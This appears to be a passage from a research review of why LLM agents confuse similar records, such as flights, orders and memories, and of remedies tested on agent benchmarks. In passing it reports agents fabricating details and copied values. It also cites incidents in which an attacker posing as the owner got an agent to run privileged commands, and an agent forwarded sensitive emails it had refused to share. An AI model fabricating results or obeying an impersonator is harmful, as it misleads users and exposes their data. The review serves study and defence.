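In *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) produced the U-shaped recall curve by training two sizes of GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 nouns. Some models learned to repeat the whole list in any order, and others to repeat only the last one to seven words. The first task led models to start from the beginning of the list, while the second led them to favour the end. GPT-2 models that learned both tasks together recalled the middle of the list worst. The Llama model's recall was almost perfect at every position, though it too began from either end.

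They interpret the U-shaped curve as an adaptation to these two demands. Ordinary text plausibly involves both, since the next word usually depends on the last few words but sometimes on something much earlier. But they didn't measure how often that happens in real training data.

The model's design also affected the results in these experiments. T5, which can read its input in both directions, showed no preference for the start of the list after learning to repeat all of it. A recurrent network, which reads from left to right without a transformer's attention layers, did favor the start of the list.

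Salvatore and colleagues also examined attention sinks, which are tokens at the start of a text that attract a lot of attention but carry little meaning. Disrupting the layers with strong sinks removed the recall advantage for the start of the list and, in the GPT-2 models trained on both tasks, the whole U-shaped curve. But it also reduced those models' recall across the entire list, so the sinks may support recall in general, not just of the first words.

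*Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) reports a U-shaped recall curve for Falcon Mamba 7B, which isn't a transformer. This is another difficulty for explanations based only on attention. The drop in the middle was deeper when every fact in the list used the same relation than when the relations varied. Similarity may therefore make a position effect worse, as it did when researchers surrounded a maths problem with other unanswered problems.

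### Telling the explanations apart

A direct test would train the same large transformer several times, on texts that differ only in where the useful information lies, and then measure accuracy at every position. The transformer's design would be responsible if the U-shaped accuracy curve appeared even after training on evenly spread information, whereas the data would be responsible if accuracy was highest wherever the training texts had placed the useful information.

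Wu and colleagues trained small attention networks to find the matching label among eight items. When the right item was equally likely to be anywhere in the training lists, deeper networks favoured the start but did not show the U-shaped preference for both the start and the end. The U appeared when the right item was always first or last in training and the network had a positional encoding. Without the encoding, a network with causal masking learned to favour only the start. In these networks, the design favoured the start and the training data produced the rest of the pattern. However, a two-layer network choosing among eight items is much simpler than a language-model travel agent.

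It is harder to separate the effects of design and training by measuring trained models. Rahimi and colleagues traced the importance of each position through the layers of four trained models, using windows of ten words. Scrambling the words barely changed the profiles, so the content of the text wasn't the cause. But training could have given the models a fixed bias that applies to any text. They also found that the advantage of the end grew with depth, while that of the start was weak and faded, which seems to contradict the design explanation. Part of this difference between the start and the end comes from the method, which measures the importance of each position's state at a given layer. By the last layer, only the final state feeds into the prediction.

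Researchers also need to measure influence and accuracy in the same model. When Ghaffari and colleagues hid their secret code among 20 or 50 sentences, Gemma's attention followed a U-shaped curve, but the model never got the code wrong. On 40 questions with 20 real documents each, the same model was right 52.5% of the time when the document with the answer came first and 32.5 to 40% of the time when it came later. U-shaped attention may not reduce accuracy until the task is hard enough.

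Newer models fit that view. The larger Qwen3 and DeepSeek models also use causal masking and residual connections, but the position of the relevant information has little effect on their answers to English document questions. Further training on long texts also reduced the weakness in Hunyuan-A13B. On simple retrieval, training can apparently overcome most of whatever bias the design contributes.

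When an agent mixes up records, its wrong answers could be more informative about the cause than the shape of the accuracy curve. Suppose an agent finds that F2210 is the cheapest flight from Austin to Denver but then writes down a different number. If the model represents position imprecisely, the wrong flight should usually be F2204 or F2216, the neighbours on either side. If the records compete for attention, it should more often be F2113, which matches "cheapest" even better, and its distance from F2210 should matter little.

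Researchers could count such errors in any model, including commercial models whose internal states only their developers can examine. In the published TravelPlanner error, both legs of the trip have the same flight number. This looks more like competition between records than a slip to the next row, though simple repetition could also explain it.

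## What is seen when agents work with tools

Most of the experiments so far gave a model one text and asked questions about it. An agent chooses what to read, receives it in parts and then acts on it, so it can fail in more ways. Studies of agents using tools are more realistic, but it is harder to tell why a particular run failed.

### The same tasks with more data

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) kept the wording of 15 office tasks fixed and varied how much data the agent had to read. In one task, the agent finds a student's final exams on a course website and in emails, then lists them in a spreadsheet. Other tasks involve checking invoices or an online shop's stock. The agents used local imitations of services such as email, Google Calendar and the database BigQuery.

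To measure the amount of data, the researchers ran a script that made the necessary tool calls, and counted the tokens in all the outputs. They used seven sizes, from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, with five random versions of each task at each size. That makes 75 runs per model and size. A run succeeds only if the files and databases end up in the correct state. These are the success rates at five of the seven sizes:

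| Model | Context window | 8,000 | 64,000 | 96,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200,000 | 96.0% | 65.3% | 45.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 400,000 | 72.0% | 52.0% | 44.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050,000 | 64.0% | 36.0% | 32.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 130,000 | 78.7% | 45.3% | 16.0% | 10.7% | 6.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 200,000 | 69.3% | 28.0% | 22.7% | 20.0% | 5.3% |
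| GLM-4.7 | 200,000 | 76.0% | 28.0% | 14.7% | 10.7% | 5.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 260,000 | 74.7% | 25.3% | 13.3% | 8.0% | 2.7% |

With 75 runs, each figure has a margin of error of up to about 11 points, but the falls are much larger than that.

### What else grew with the data

Zeng and colleagues designed the benchmark to isolate the effect of context length, but the similarity and position of records changed along with length. They produced the extra data by filling in templates for courses, exams, announcements and emails, so a larger version of a task also has more records that look alike. They also didn't control where the needed records ended up in the context.

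The task can also grow. A student with more courses has more exams to list, and one wrong entry fails the whole run. As with travel plans, small error rates add up. If each entry were 99% likely to be correct and errors were independent, 90% of 10-entry lists would be correct, but only 37% of 100-entry lists. The success rate would fall steeply even if the agent read each record as accurately as before.

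Some contexts also exceeded the model's window, and the harness then dropped the oldest text. At the 128,000-token size, Claude runs averaged 433,000 tokens, more than twice the model's window. At 256,000, they averaged 1.84 million, largely because the agent had to refetch text the harness had cut. DeepSeek's success rate fell from 45.3% to 16.0% between the 64,000 and 96,000 sizes, as its average run grew from 130,000 tokens, the size of its window, to 254,000.

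Truncation doesn't explain the whole drop in success, though. At the 64,000 size, Claude's average run was 114,000 tokens, well within its context window, and its success rate had already fallen by 31 points. GPT-5.2's runs never averaged more than 158,000 tokens, far below its limit of 400,000.

Some agents probably also failed more often as the data grew because they read too little of it, although an agent can sometimes avoid reading everything by filtering the data in a query. When the data doubled from 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2's average run grew by only 12%, so context length can't explain much of the fall in its success rate from 38.7% to 21.3%. The agent took in about 125,000 tokens of tool output, half of what the researchers' script had counted. MiniMax-M2.1's runs shrank from 134,000 tokens to 82,000, and its success rate fell from 20.0% to 5.3%.

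### Later models

Success rates have risen since those tests. *Context as an Environment* (Lin, Ang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best earlier result at 256,000 tokens was 49.3%, from a plain agent running on MiniMax M3. M3's predecessor, M2.1, had scored 5.3%. The paper's own agent, running on Qwen3.8-Max, reached 89.3% at 128,000 tokens and 86.7% at 256,000. This agent keeps tool results outside the context and searches them with code, so its scores are weak evidence of how well the model itself would handle that much text in its context.

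In another setup, *Folio* (2026) had an agent do 15 of the tasks one after another in a single session, so its history grew with each task. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a 128,000-token window and a method for condensing old history, and it solved 60 of 75 tasks.

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, ran the benchmark with three newer models and found that success still generally declined as the data grew. A plain agent in *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (2026) solved 22.7% of tasks at 128,000 tokens and 12.0% at 256,000. These studies used different models and harnesses, so we can't tell from their scores how much of the improvement comes from better models.

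### What went wrong in individual runs

Zeng and colleagues also read the agents' logs and describe four kinds of failure that were rare in short contexts: weaker reasoning, missed instructions, stopping early and distorted details. They illustrate each kind with one run but don't count how often it occurs, so the fall in success rates doesn't show that mix-ups became more common.

In the exam task, an agent used the announcements on the course website and ignored the exams announced by email. In the online shop, another agent fetched the first 100 products, found none that met the criteria and stopped, although the shop had more than 200.

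An agent recording the results of a website test was told to keep the existing column names, but it wrote "A_conversion_pct" where the correct file had "A_conversion %". Zeng and colleagues write that the agent never inspected the existing file, but their published log includes a call to read it. The agent may have had the right name in its context and failed to copy it.

The closest case to information confusion involves an agent that had to report every factory sensor reading outside its normal range between 11:30 and 12:30 on 19 August 2025. Its database query correctly returned a vibration of 1.61 for machine M006 at 12:30, but the agent wrote 2.46 when it copied the data into a Python script. The normal range for that machine is 0.5 to 2.0, so the report listed a healthy machine as faulty.

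The published log shows only a few of the readings, and 2.46 isn't among the others shown. It could be a reading from another machine or another time, which would make the error information confusion, or it could be fabrication. Zeng and colleagues call it hallucination, which covers both. In either case, the search worked, and the model made the error when it copied the result. If the script had run the query itself, the model would not have needed to copy anything.

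### An item from another order

*Beyond Prompts* (Zhao, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer mix-up on τ²-Retail, a benchmark in which simulated shoppers ask a customer service agent for help with their orders. When a shopper had several delivered orders, the agent sometimes treated an item from one order as part of another. In the published example, it made a tool call for order W8855135 that included item 5996159312, which belongs to order W4689314.

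Both numbers are real but wrongly paired, so this is information confusion. It occurred in 8% of runs with the original harness, across the models tested. This measures mix-ups more directly than anything in *LOCA-bench*, but it also suggests that most failures had other causes. The main test model, GPT-5.4 mini, failed about 52% of single runs with that harness. If the 8% rate held for this model, and every run with a mix-up failed, mix-ups would account for about 15% of its failures.

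The shop's software rejected the calls with an error message that didn't explain what was wrong, and agents often kept retrying. Software that keeps its own list of the items in each order can catch a mismatch between an item and an order before the shop's software rejects the call.

The study doesn't establish why agents made this error. It is consistent with interference, because orders from the same shopper look alike, but the researchers didn't vary the number of orders, their position or the length of the conversation. They also mention that the model sees only a text summary of earlier tool responses. That summary might have left it unclear which item belonged to which order.

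### Records the agent never reads

An agent can also use the wrong record because it never read the right one. The agent that stopped after 100 products did this in a benchmark, and Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026), in *Agents Don't Paginate*, found similar behavior in real use. They examined logs from software that connects coding agents to services such as project trackers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools. For one type of request, 37% of results exceeded 8,000 tokens. When a result was too long to pass on whole, the agent received the first part and could ask for the next, but no agent in the logs ever did. The logs come from a single piece of software, and nobody has checked the finding elsewhere.

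Petrova and colleagues also tested whether the order of the results matters. Five models read a description of a software problem and a list of up to 50 files, and had to name the file that needed changing. Sorting the list by keywords put the right file first in 70 to 72% of cases, up from 50%, but each model's accuracy changed by less than three points. This is some evidence against a strong position effect in short tool results, although the prompt included an instruction to ignore the order.

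The number of candidate files seemed to matter more. With the files in their original order, Claude Opus 4.7 named the right file for 97.3% of problems with at most five candidates and 87.5% of those with more than 20. For gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, the figures were 91.1% and 70.8%. Confusion between similar file names could explain this, but the longer lists came from different problems, which may have been harder for other reasons.

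Whether an agent looks further also depends on what the tool tells it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, gave agents requests such as cancelling the flight reservation for Sophia Silva when two reservations matched that name. They changed only what the search returned. The table shows how often agents went ahead with the action, averaged over 16 such requests. The newer models are Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra:

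| What the search returns | 36 older models | 3 newer models |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

When the search returned a count of two, the newer models always opened the second record and then did not proceed. Most of the older models could report the count correctly when asked separately, but most of those still proceeded in at least a quarter of runs, even though the count was in their context.

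When there was no sign of a second record, even the newer models almost always went ahead. More careful reading can't prevent this, because the agent sees the same kind of result whether one reservation exists or two. Unless it asks the user or gets more information from another tool, it will go ahead equally often in both cases.

The same thing happened in longer conversations. In τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, one search tool returns only the first customer with a given name and postcode. The researchers added a second customer who shared both and put that customer first. Thirteen older models then changed the wrong customer's records or used that customer's payment method in 23.2% of conversations, and two newer models did so in about a fifth.

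The right record wasn't in the context, so neither its position nor interference can have caused the error, even though the outcome looks like information confusion. In another version, the search returned both customers, and the simulated customer could give a street address to tell them apart. The older models still changed the wrong account in 4.2% of conversations, and in 1.1% they did so without raising the question of which account was right. Some of those cases may be genuine mix-ups.

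Tools that hide records are common, but most hide fewer than this one. In a survey of 418 search tools, about two in five of the general-purpose tools that limit their results gave no sign that more existed. Nearly all of those could return at least ten results, so two customers with the same name would both appear, but a search that matches sixty flights could leave out the cheapest.

### A diagnosis of long tasks

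Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, looked more broadly at why agents fail at long tasks. They collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. They lengthened the tasks by adding necessary steps rather than more data. Success rates dropped sharply beyond a certain number of steps. That number was lowest for websites and higher for databases and operating systems.

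A language model then sorted the failures into seven categories. Bad plans, misunderstood instructions, unnoticed changes in the environment and accumulated earlier mistakes made up 72.5% of them. The other 27.5% were false assumptions, forgotten instructions and memory limits. The boundaries between categories aren't sharp. When two experts labelled the same 40 failures, their agreement was 0.61, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

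None of the categories covers mixed-up records, and the published examples suggest that such errors would be scattered across several. One agent cites a comment with few votes, which it has just seen, as the highest-rated answer. This counts as a planning error because the agent didn't sort the comments first. Another agent takes an action meant for Mark Johnson's profile page while the browser still shows Mike Chen's. This counts as a failure to notice the state of the environment.

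Wang and colleagues distinguish information that has dropped out of the context, which they call "memory limitation", from information that is still there but goes unused, which they call "catastrophic forgetting". Only catastrophic forgetting could come from position or interference. But most of their examples of it involve an instruction, such as a warning not to touch the payments data, rather than one record among many.

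They also apply the seven categories to incidents with OpenClaw, an agent system that handles email, taken from a study called *Agents of Chaos*. In one, an agent refused to share emails containing sensitive data but agreed to forward them. In another, two agents relayed messages to each other endlessly. In a third, an attacker who posed as the owner got an agent to run privileged commands. No incident on their list involves two similar records, but they chose the incidents to illustrate the seven categories, none of which covers mixing up records.

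Mix-ups may also be harder to spot than an endless exchange of messages. The retail software rejected an item that wasn't in the order, but a booking system might well accept a valid flight number for the wrong leg of a trip. The log would then show a successful booking, and the traveller might be the first to notice the mistake.

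## Trials of changing what the model reads

Developers can try to prevent mix-ups without changing the model by moving the important records within the context, removing the others, or keeping tool results out of the context altogether. Moving records is meant to counter the effect of position, removing similar ones to reduce interference, and shortening the text to counter the effect of length, although most remedies do more than one of these. Most trials scored only the final answer, so an improvement could come from fewer mix-ups or from something else, such as more thorough searching.

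### Putting key documents at the ends

If a model neglects the middle of its context, the harness can put the most relevant documents at the start or end. This takes almost no extra work once a search system has ranked them, but with real search results Cuconasu and colleagues found no meaningful improvement over a random order. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 71.7% of questions correctly when the highest-ranked of five passages were in the positions it used best, and 71.0% when the order was random. Putting the passages most likely to mislead it in the positions it used least well gave 70.8%. The much larger Llama 3.3 70B scored between 74.3% and 75.5% across all five orderings tested.

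Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, corrected the model's attention instead. They tested Vicuna 7B, a small open model, on the 20-document questions from the original "lost in the middle" experiment. When the answer was in the tenth document and the model got the question wrong, its reply usually resembled a document it had given a lot of attention, often the first one, regardless of that document's content.

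They treated the attention a document receives as a sum:

attention = relevance + position bias + noise

The researchers measured the position bias by putting the same dummy document in each position and recording how much attention it received. They then estimated a real document's relevance by subtracting the dummy's attention at the same position from the real document's attention. Suppose the first document gets 0.09 and the dummy gets 0.08 in that position, while the tenth document gets 0.05 and the dummy gets 0.02. The tenth document has the higher corrected score, 0.03 against 0.01, even though the first gets more attention.

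When the answer was in the middle of 20 documents, raw attention ranked the right document among the top three for 20.5% of questions, compared with 68.3% for attention corrected for position bias. This suggests that the model's attention often did respond to the right document, but position bias outweighed that response. Applying the correction while the model wrote its answers raised accuracy by up to 15 percentage points. The method needs the model's attention weights, which outside developers don't have for commercial models, and extra computation to measure attention to the dummy document.

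### One correction or five rounds of sorting

Another method, attention sorting, reorders the documents by how much attention the model gives them. The software measures this attention when the model starts an answer. It then moves the documents with the most attention to the end, where many models use information best, and repeats the process. With five rounds, the model generates five answers and the software keeps only the last.

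Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, tested whether correcting for position bias could make the extra rounds unnecessary. An automated research system designed and ran the study and wrote most of the paper, which the human authors then reviewed. Instead of using a dummy, the system estimated the bias from the other documents in the prompt, on the assumption that nearly all of them were irrelevant. It tested two models from the Llama 2 family on 600 questions, each with about 166 documents and 28,000 tokens:

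| Method | LLaMA-2-7B-32K-Instruct | YaRN-Llama-2-7b-64k |
|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 72.8% | 35.8% |
| One round | 94.8% | 47.2% |
| One round with correction | 94.8% | 55.8% |
| Five rounds | 95.5% | 70.7% |

For the first model, a single uncorrected round already moved the right document almost to the end, so the correction added nothing. For the second model, which is strongly biased towards the end of its context, the correction closed 37% of the gap between one round and five. That figure may be too high, because the system's settings were chosen using the test questions.

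Repeated sorting must therefore do more than cancel a bias that this correction can estimate. Perhaps a relevant document far from the end gets too little attention to stand out from the noise until an earlier round moves it closer. The study didn't test this explanation.

### How much better ordering could still gain

These were weak models with large position effects. A model with a small position gap has little to gain even from perfect reordering. If the right document is equally likely to be in any of the tested positions, always moving it to the best one raises accuracy by this amount:

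gain = accuracy at the best position − average accuracy over all positions

In the 2023 experiment with 20 passages, putting the answer passage first would raise GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy from 61.1%, its average across the tested positions, to 75.8%, a gain of 14.7 points. For GPT-5.2, the gain must be less than the 2.1-point gap that Li and colleagues measured in English.

A travel plan also draws on many records, and they can't all be at the end of the context. It is easier to repeat the user's request there. A similar change helped models solve maths problems buried among other problems, but it may help less when the buried item is a record.

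Changing the prompt can also affect position bias when a model chooses from a short list. In the multiple-choice tests by Li and colleagues, adding "Let's think step by step" reduced the gap between answer positions from 12.1 points to 2.7 for Qwen3-235B and from 8.1 to 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4, but it made replies longer. GPT-5.2's gap didn't change. Adding five example questions with answers but no reasoning sometimes widened the gap considerably, from 1.6 points to 10.1 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 15.3 to 56.9 for the tiny Qwen3-1.7B. The correct answers in such examples may not be spread evenly over the options, which can teach the model to favour one.

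These trials measured correct answers or how highly the right document ranked, and none counted mix-ups. Reordering also needs a good ranking, and software that can pick out the right records could instead leave out the rest.

### Keeping only the best matches

Filtering reduces the number of records that compete with the right one. In the theorem by Ghaffari and colleagues, the limit on accuracy depends on Φ(*b*/σ)^*N*, where *N* is the number of distractors. If a filter keeps only *K* of them, the exponent becomes *K*. With the threshold at three standard deviations, cutting the distractors from 3,711 to 16 raises this factor from 0.007 to 0.98.

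The filter may also throw away the evidence. If it does so with a probability of at most η, the limit becomes:

accuracy ≤ η + *a*₀ + (1 − *a*₀) · Φ(*b*/σ)^*K*

The formula adds η because a model might still answer correctly without the evidence. It gives only an upper limit on accuracy, so measuring how much harm lost evidence does requires an experiment. Ghaffari and colleagues ran one with GPT-4.1.

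The researchers used 100 questions that each require two particular paragraphs, and added other paragraphs until the context reached one of seven lengths, from 4,000 to 512,000 tokens. GPT-4.1 answered each question once with the full text and once with only the 16 paragraphs that best matched the question's keywords. The researchers kept those paragraphs in their original order so that filtering shortened the text without reordering it. They chose 16 because, on a separate set of questions, it was the smallest number they tried that kept both needed paragraphs at least 90% of the time in contexts of up to 32,000 tokens.

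The filter did not improve GPT-4.1's accuracy on texts of up to 32,000 tokens. The model got 65 to 68 questions right with the full text and 62 to 65 with the filtered text, and none of the differences was statistically significant. TravelPlanner's supplied data is well under 32,000 tokens.

At greater lengths, accuracy with the full text fell to between 57% and 59%, and the filter began to help on some questions while hurting on others. Ghaffari and colleagues then repeated the longer tests with more paragraphs. The last two columns, worked out from their percentages, split the net change in correct answers by whether the filter had kept both needed paragraphs:

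| Length in tokens | Paragraphs kept | Questions with all evidence kept | Correct, full text | Correct, filtered | Change where evidence was kept | Change where it was lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128,000 | 16 | 86 | 59 | 64 | +6 | −1 |
| 128,000 | 64 | 94 | 59 | 62 | +4 | −1 |
| 256,000 | 16 | 82 | 59 | 58 | +5 | −6 |
| 256,000 | 128 | 94 | 59 | 64 | +6 | −1 |
| 512,000 | 16 | 79 | 57 | 59 | +9 | −7 |
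| 512,000 | 192 | 93 | 57 | 64 | +9 | −2 |

At 512,000 tokens, the model gained nine correct answers with the strict filter and lost seven. Keeping 192 paragraphs preserved the gain and avoided most of the loss, with a prompt of about 25,000 tokens, a twentieth of the full text. This was the best result, but the improvement of seven correct answers out of 100 is of borderline statistical significance (*p* = 0.09).

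The trial is better evidence about length than about similarity, because most of the added paragraphs came from a general pool and had little to do with the question. A keyword filter also tends to keep whatever resembles the question, including the most confusing distractors. Ghaffari and colleagues scored only whether each answer was right. They didn't check whether wrong answers came from another paragraph, so they couldn't tell if the filter reduced information confusion.

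A flight search would be harder for this kind of filter. If sixty flights go from Austin to Denver, they all match the same keywords, so a filter that kept 16 of them could easily drop the cheapest. Filtering by route and date, then sorting by price, would be safer.

### Memories from the wrong occasion

Agents that work with the same person for weeks often save short notes, called memories, outside the context and search them later. These notes can be very similar, so a question such as "What did Sarah decide after the appointment in late March?" may match notes on several of Sarah's appointments. *RaMem* (Yang, Kan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "context collapse" for a search that finds related notes from the wrong occasion.

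Their system, RaMem, stores each memory with the people involved, the date of the event if known, and the dates of the conversation in which it came up. When a question arrives, a model picks out the conditions that a valid memory should meet. If the question concerns the period from *t*₁ to *t*₂, a memory from a conversation that ran from *s*₁ to *s*₂ fits when the two periods overlap:

*s*₁ ≤ *t*₂ and *s*₂ ≥ *t*₁

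Memories that fit go to the top of the list. The rest stay lower on the list in case the system has misread the date. The model that writes the answer also reads the dates and names beside each memory.

RaMem is designed to reduce interference, and its trial is the only one here that counted confusable items directly. Yang and colleagues measured how often the top result was a related memory from the wrong occasion. That share was lower with RaMem than with an earlier system, SimpleMem. It fell from 43.7% to 35.0% with GPT-4.1-mini, from 45.9% to 38.5% with Qwen3-8B, and from 54.1% to 48.0% with Qwen2.5-3B. Part of this analysis used questions chosen because SimpleMem had returned a wrong-occasion memory in its top five results, which biases the comparison against SimpleMem.

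To check that the dates were responsible, the researchers shuffled them among the memories and left the text unchanged. On questions where RaMem had used a date, the share with the right memory in the top ten fell from 80.7% to 23.6% with GPT-4.1-mini, and a memory from the wrong occasion ranked first 81.6% of the time, up from 26.4%. A system like this therefore depends on attaching the right date to each memory, and records can also get mixed up at that step.

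These counts measure only what the search returned. Another test comes closer to measuring how the model uses those results. When Yang and colleagues removed the dates and names from the memories before the model read them, the search results stayed the same but the answers got worse. On a 100-point scale for word overlap with the correct answer, GPT-4.1-mini's score fell from 59.6 to 56.3 and Qwen3-8B's from 52.3 to 42.5. Labels that distinguish similar records can evidently help a model read them as well as help a search find them.

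RaMem's average overlap score was between 3.7 and 7.4 points higher than SimpleMem's across the four models tested, when both are calculated as the plain average of scores on four types of question. Yang and colleagues report a larger gain with GPT-4.1-mini, from 43.2 to 54.2, but only SimpleMem's 43.2 is a plain average. RaMem's would be 47.4. RaMem needs an extra step to analyse each question, but it did at least as well with ten memories in the context as SimpleMem did with twenty.

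### Managing a growing context

In a long task, the harness can trim the context as the agent works, or give the agent ways to manage it. Zeng and colleagues compared six such remedies on *LOCA-bench*, their set of office tasks, with 128,000 tokens of data to read:

- Clearing old tool results deletes half of the accumulated calls and outputs whenever the context passes a set length.
- Clearing old reasoning deletes what the model wrote to itself in all but the latest turn.
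- Summarising replaces the whole history with a summary by the model.
- Showing the remaining budget tells the model after every tool call how much room is left.
- Memory files let the model save notes and read them later.
- Programmatic tool calling lets the model write code that calls the tools, so that only the code's final output enters the context.

The table shows the share of 75 runs that succeeded, with the average length of a run in thousands of tokens, including any text later deleted:

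| Remedy | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% (191) | 21.3% (101) | 38.7% (141) |
| Clearing old tool results | 12.0% (206) | 24.0% (187) | 40.0% (181) |
| Clearing old reasoning | 12.0% (183) | 28.0% (399) | 37.3% (187) |
| Summarising | 13.3% (1,476) | 24.0% (138) | 36.0% (107) |
| Showing the remaining budget | 4.0% (149) | 33.3% (142) | 41.3% (617) |
| Memory files | 8.0% (153) | 30.7% (116) | 44.0% (157) |
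| Programmatic tool calling | 24.0% (103) | 30.7% (76) | 49.3% (102) |

The result of a single run can shift the score by 1.3 points, so many of these changes mean little. Deleting or summarising text barely helped GPT-5.2. This may be partly because both methods started only at 200,000 tokens, while the model's average run without them was 141,000 tokens long, so many runs probably never reached that point. The trial also didn't measure how often a summary introduced a mix-up, which would be hard to correct once the original records were gone.

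Some remedies reduced the number of completed runs or made runs much longer for little gain. When given information about how much room was left in its context window, DeepSeek-V3.2 completed three runs instead of eight. GPT-5.2 completed two more runs with the same information, but its average run became more than four times as long. Summarising let DeepSeek-V3.2 continue far beyond its context window, to an average of almost 1.5 million tokens, but produced only two extra successes.

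Programmatic tool calling was the only remedy that clearly helped all three models, and it also produced the shortest runs. In one published example, the agent had to find products that were low in stock. It wrote code that fetched all the shop's products page by page and kept only those whose stock was below their threshold. The model never had to read the full catalogue or copy stock levels itself.

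The improvement depended on the implementation. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 34.0% of runs without programmatic tool calling and 40.0% with the researchers' version of it. It succeeded in 49.3% with Anthropic's own version, perhaps because Anthropic had trained the model to use something similar.

Running the same model inside Anthropic's ready-made agent software, which combines summaries, search and helper agents, lowered its success rate to 26.7%. The helpers are meant to keep the context small, but Claude sent them to collect quizzes and assignments without the tools they needed. It then had to do the work itself as its context filled up, and eventually fabricated some of the details.

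Programmatic tool calling shortens the context, removes similar records from it, reduces copying and makes searches more thorough. Any of these could explain the gain, since Zeng and colleagues scored only whether each run succeeded. Programmatic tool calling is still a more promising way to reduce mix-ups than asking a model to ignore old values, which had little effect on lists of changing values.

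### When the agent doesn't open the report

Many harnesses keep tool output out of the context more simply, by saving it to a file that the agent can open. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* that this can lower accuracy even when the agent has done the calculation correctly.

In one trial, agents answered 158 multiple-choice questions with PHREEQC, a program that simulates the chemistry of water. Each simulation produces a long report. In one version, the harness pasted the report into the context, cutting the middle out of any report longer than 100,000 characters. In the other, the agent received a table of contents and could open the sections it wanted. Agents could also tell PHREEQC to write chosen values to a second file, which gave the same results to more digits than the report did.

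With the table of contents, accuracy fell by 11.3 points for GPT-5.1 and 7.9 for GPT-5.2, although the drop for GPT-5.2 wasn't statistically significant on its own. Accuracy changed by less than a point for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. The table of contents reduced input tokens by only 6 to 13% for the three GPT models.

PHREEQC always gives the same output for the same input, so the researchers could rerun all 11,007 simulations and find where each answer went wrong. These are the results for questions with numeric answers:

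| Step | GPT-5.2, report | GPT-5.2, contents | GPT-5.1, report | GPT-5.1, contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed the right value | 65.0% | 62.5% | 52.6% | 54.5% |
| Saw it, if computed | 96.6% | 90.7% | 98.6% | 85.3% |
| Answered with it, if seen | 95.3% | 82.4% | 94.4% | 85.3% |

Multiplying the rates for the three steps gives the share of runs in which the agent computed the right value, saw it and answered with it. For GPT-5.2, this share fell from 60% to 47%, almost entirely because of drops in the last two rates.

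The GPT models often did not open the report. GPT-5.2 skipped it in 60% of runs, GPT-5.1 in 53% and GPT-5.4 in 42%, compared with about 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. They usually answered from the second file instead. In one run, GPT-5.1 read a pH of 2.75065 there, cut off the extra digits instead of rounding, and chose 2.750 rather than 2.751, the correct answer in the report. When a value could lead to this mistake, GPT-5.2 made it 26 times out of 35, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 once out of 35.

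To rule out differences in the simulations, Zhang and colleagues stopped 131 GPT-5.2 runs, each after its first successful simulation. They continued each run three times with the report and three times with the table of contents. Accuracy was 71.2% with the report and 61.8% with the table of contents, so the way the harness delivered the output caused the loss of accuracy.

Telling the agents how to round didn't help. GPT-5.2 still skipped the report in 55% of runs and chose the wrong option 17 times out of 25. Telling them to answer from the report worked much better. They almost always opened it, and when they saw the right value, they answered with it about 99% of the time. GPT-5.2 returned to roughly the accuracy it had with the report in its context, while GPT-5.1 recovered only part of its loss. GPT-5.4 gained about eight points from this instruction, although the table of contents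 had not lowered its accuracy overall. Pasting in the report whenever it fitted, and using the table of contents otherwise, worked about as well as the instruction for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

These errors aren't information confusion, because both files held the right value for the same simulation. The loss also depended on questions whose options differed only in the last digit. But unlike the *LOCA-bench* trial, the study followed each value from the tool to the answer, and the problem it found could also affect travel-planning agents. An agent that saves notes on a flight search may later plan from them without reopening the results, and a mistake in the notes would then end up in the plan.

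## Trials of checks and code outside the model

The model still has to copy the details correctly, even after changes to what it reads. The harness can also check those details before the agent acts. Because it runs every search, it can keep its own table of the results and look up any flight exactly. A record's position, the number of similar records and the length of the context don't affect this lookup.

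The check has to compare each detail with the record it belongs to, not just with anything the agent has read. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent refunding charge C2. If the agent has read the amount $49.99 only on charge C1, it has no evidence for C2's amount, even if the two amounts are equal. Checking the format isn't enough either. Many systems reject a call with a missing or malformed value, but *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that well-formed values go unaudited. A format check would accept F2113 because it is a well-formed flight number.

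### Checking the Denver plan

The faulty Denver plan uses F2113 for both legs and gives a total of $192. Suppose the agent has to submit a number, route, date and price for each leg, and the harness looks up each leg by number, route and date before booking. The outbound leg has a match, but no record has the number F2113 and the route Austin to Denver, so the harness blocks the booking and returns a list of the flights that do go that way. If the agent then submits F2210, the lookup succeeds, but the recorded prices add up to $205, over the $200 limit. The agent can now tell the user that no round trip fits.

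The date matters because an airline may use the same flight number every day. The table shows which checks catch four faulty return legs. For the last one, the budget is $250 instead of $200:

| Return leg in the plan | Number only | Number, route and date | Price as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| F2231 at $89 (made up) | Caught | Caught | Caught |
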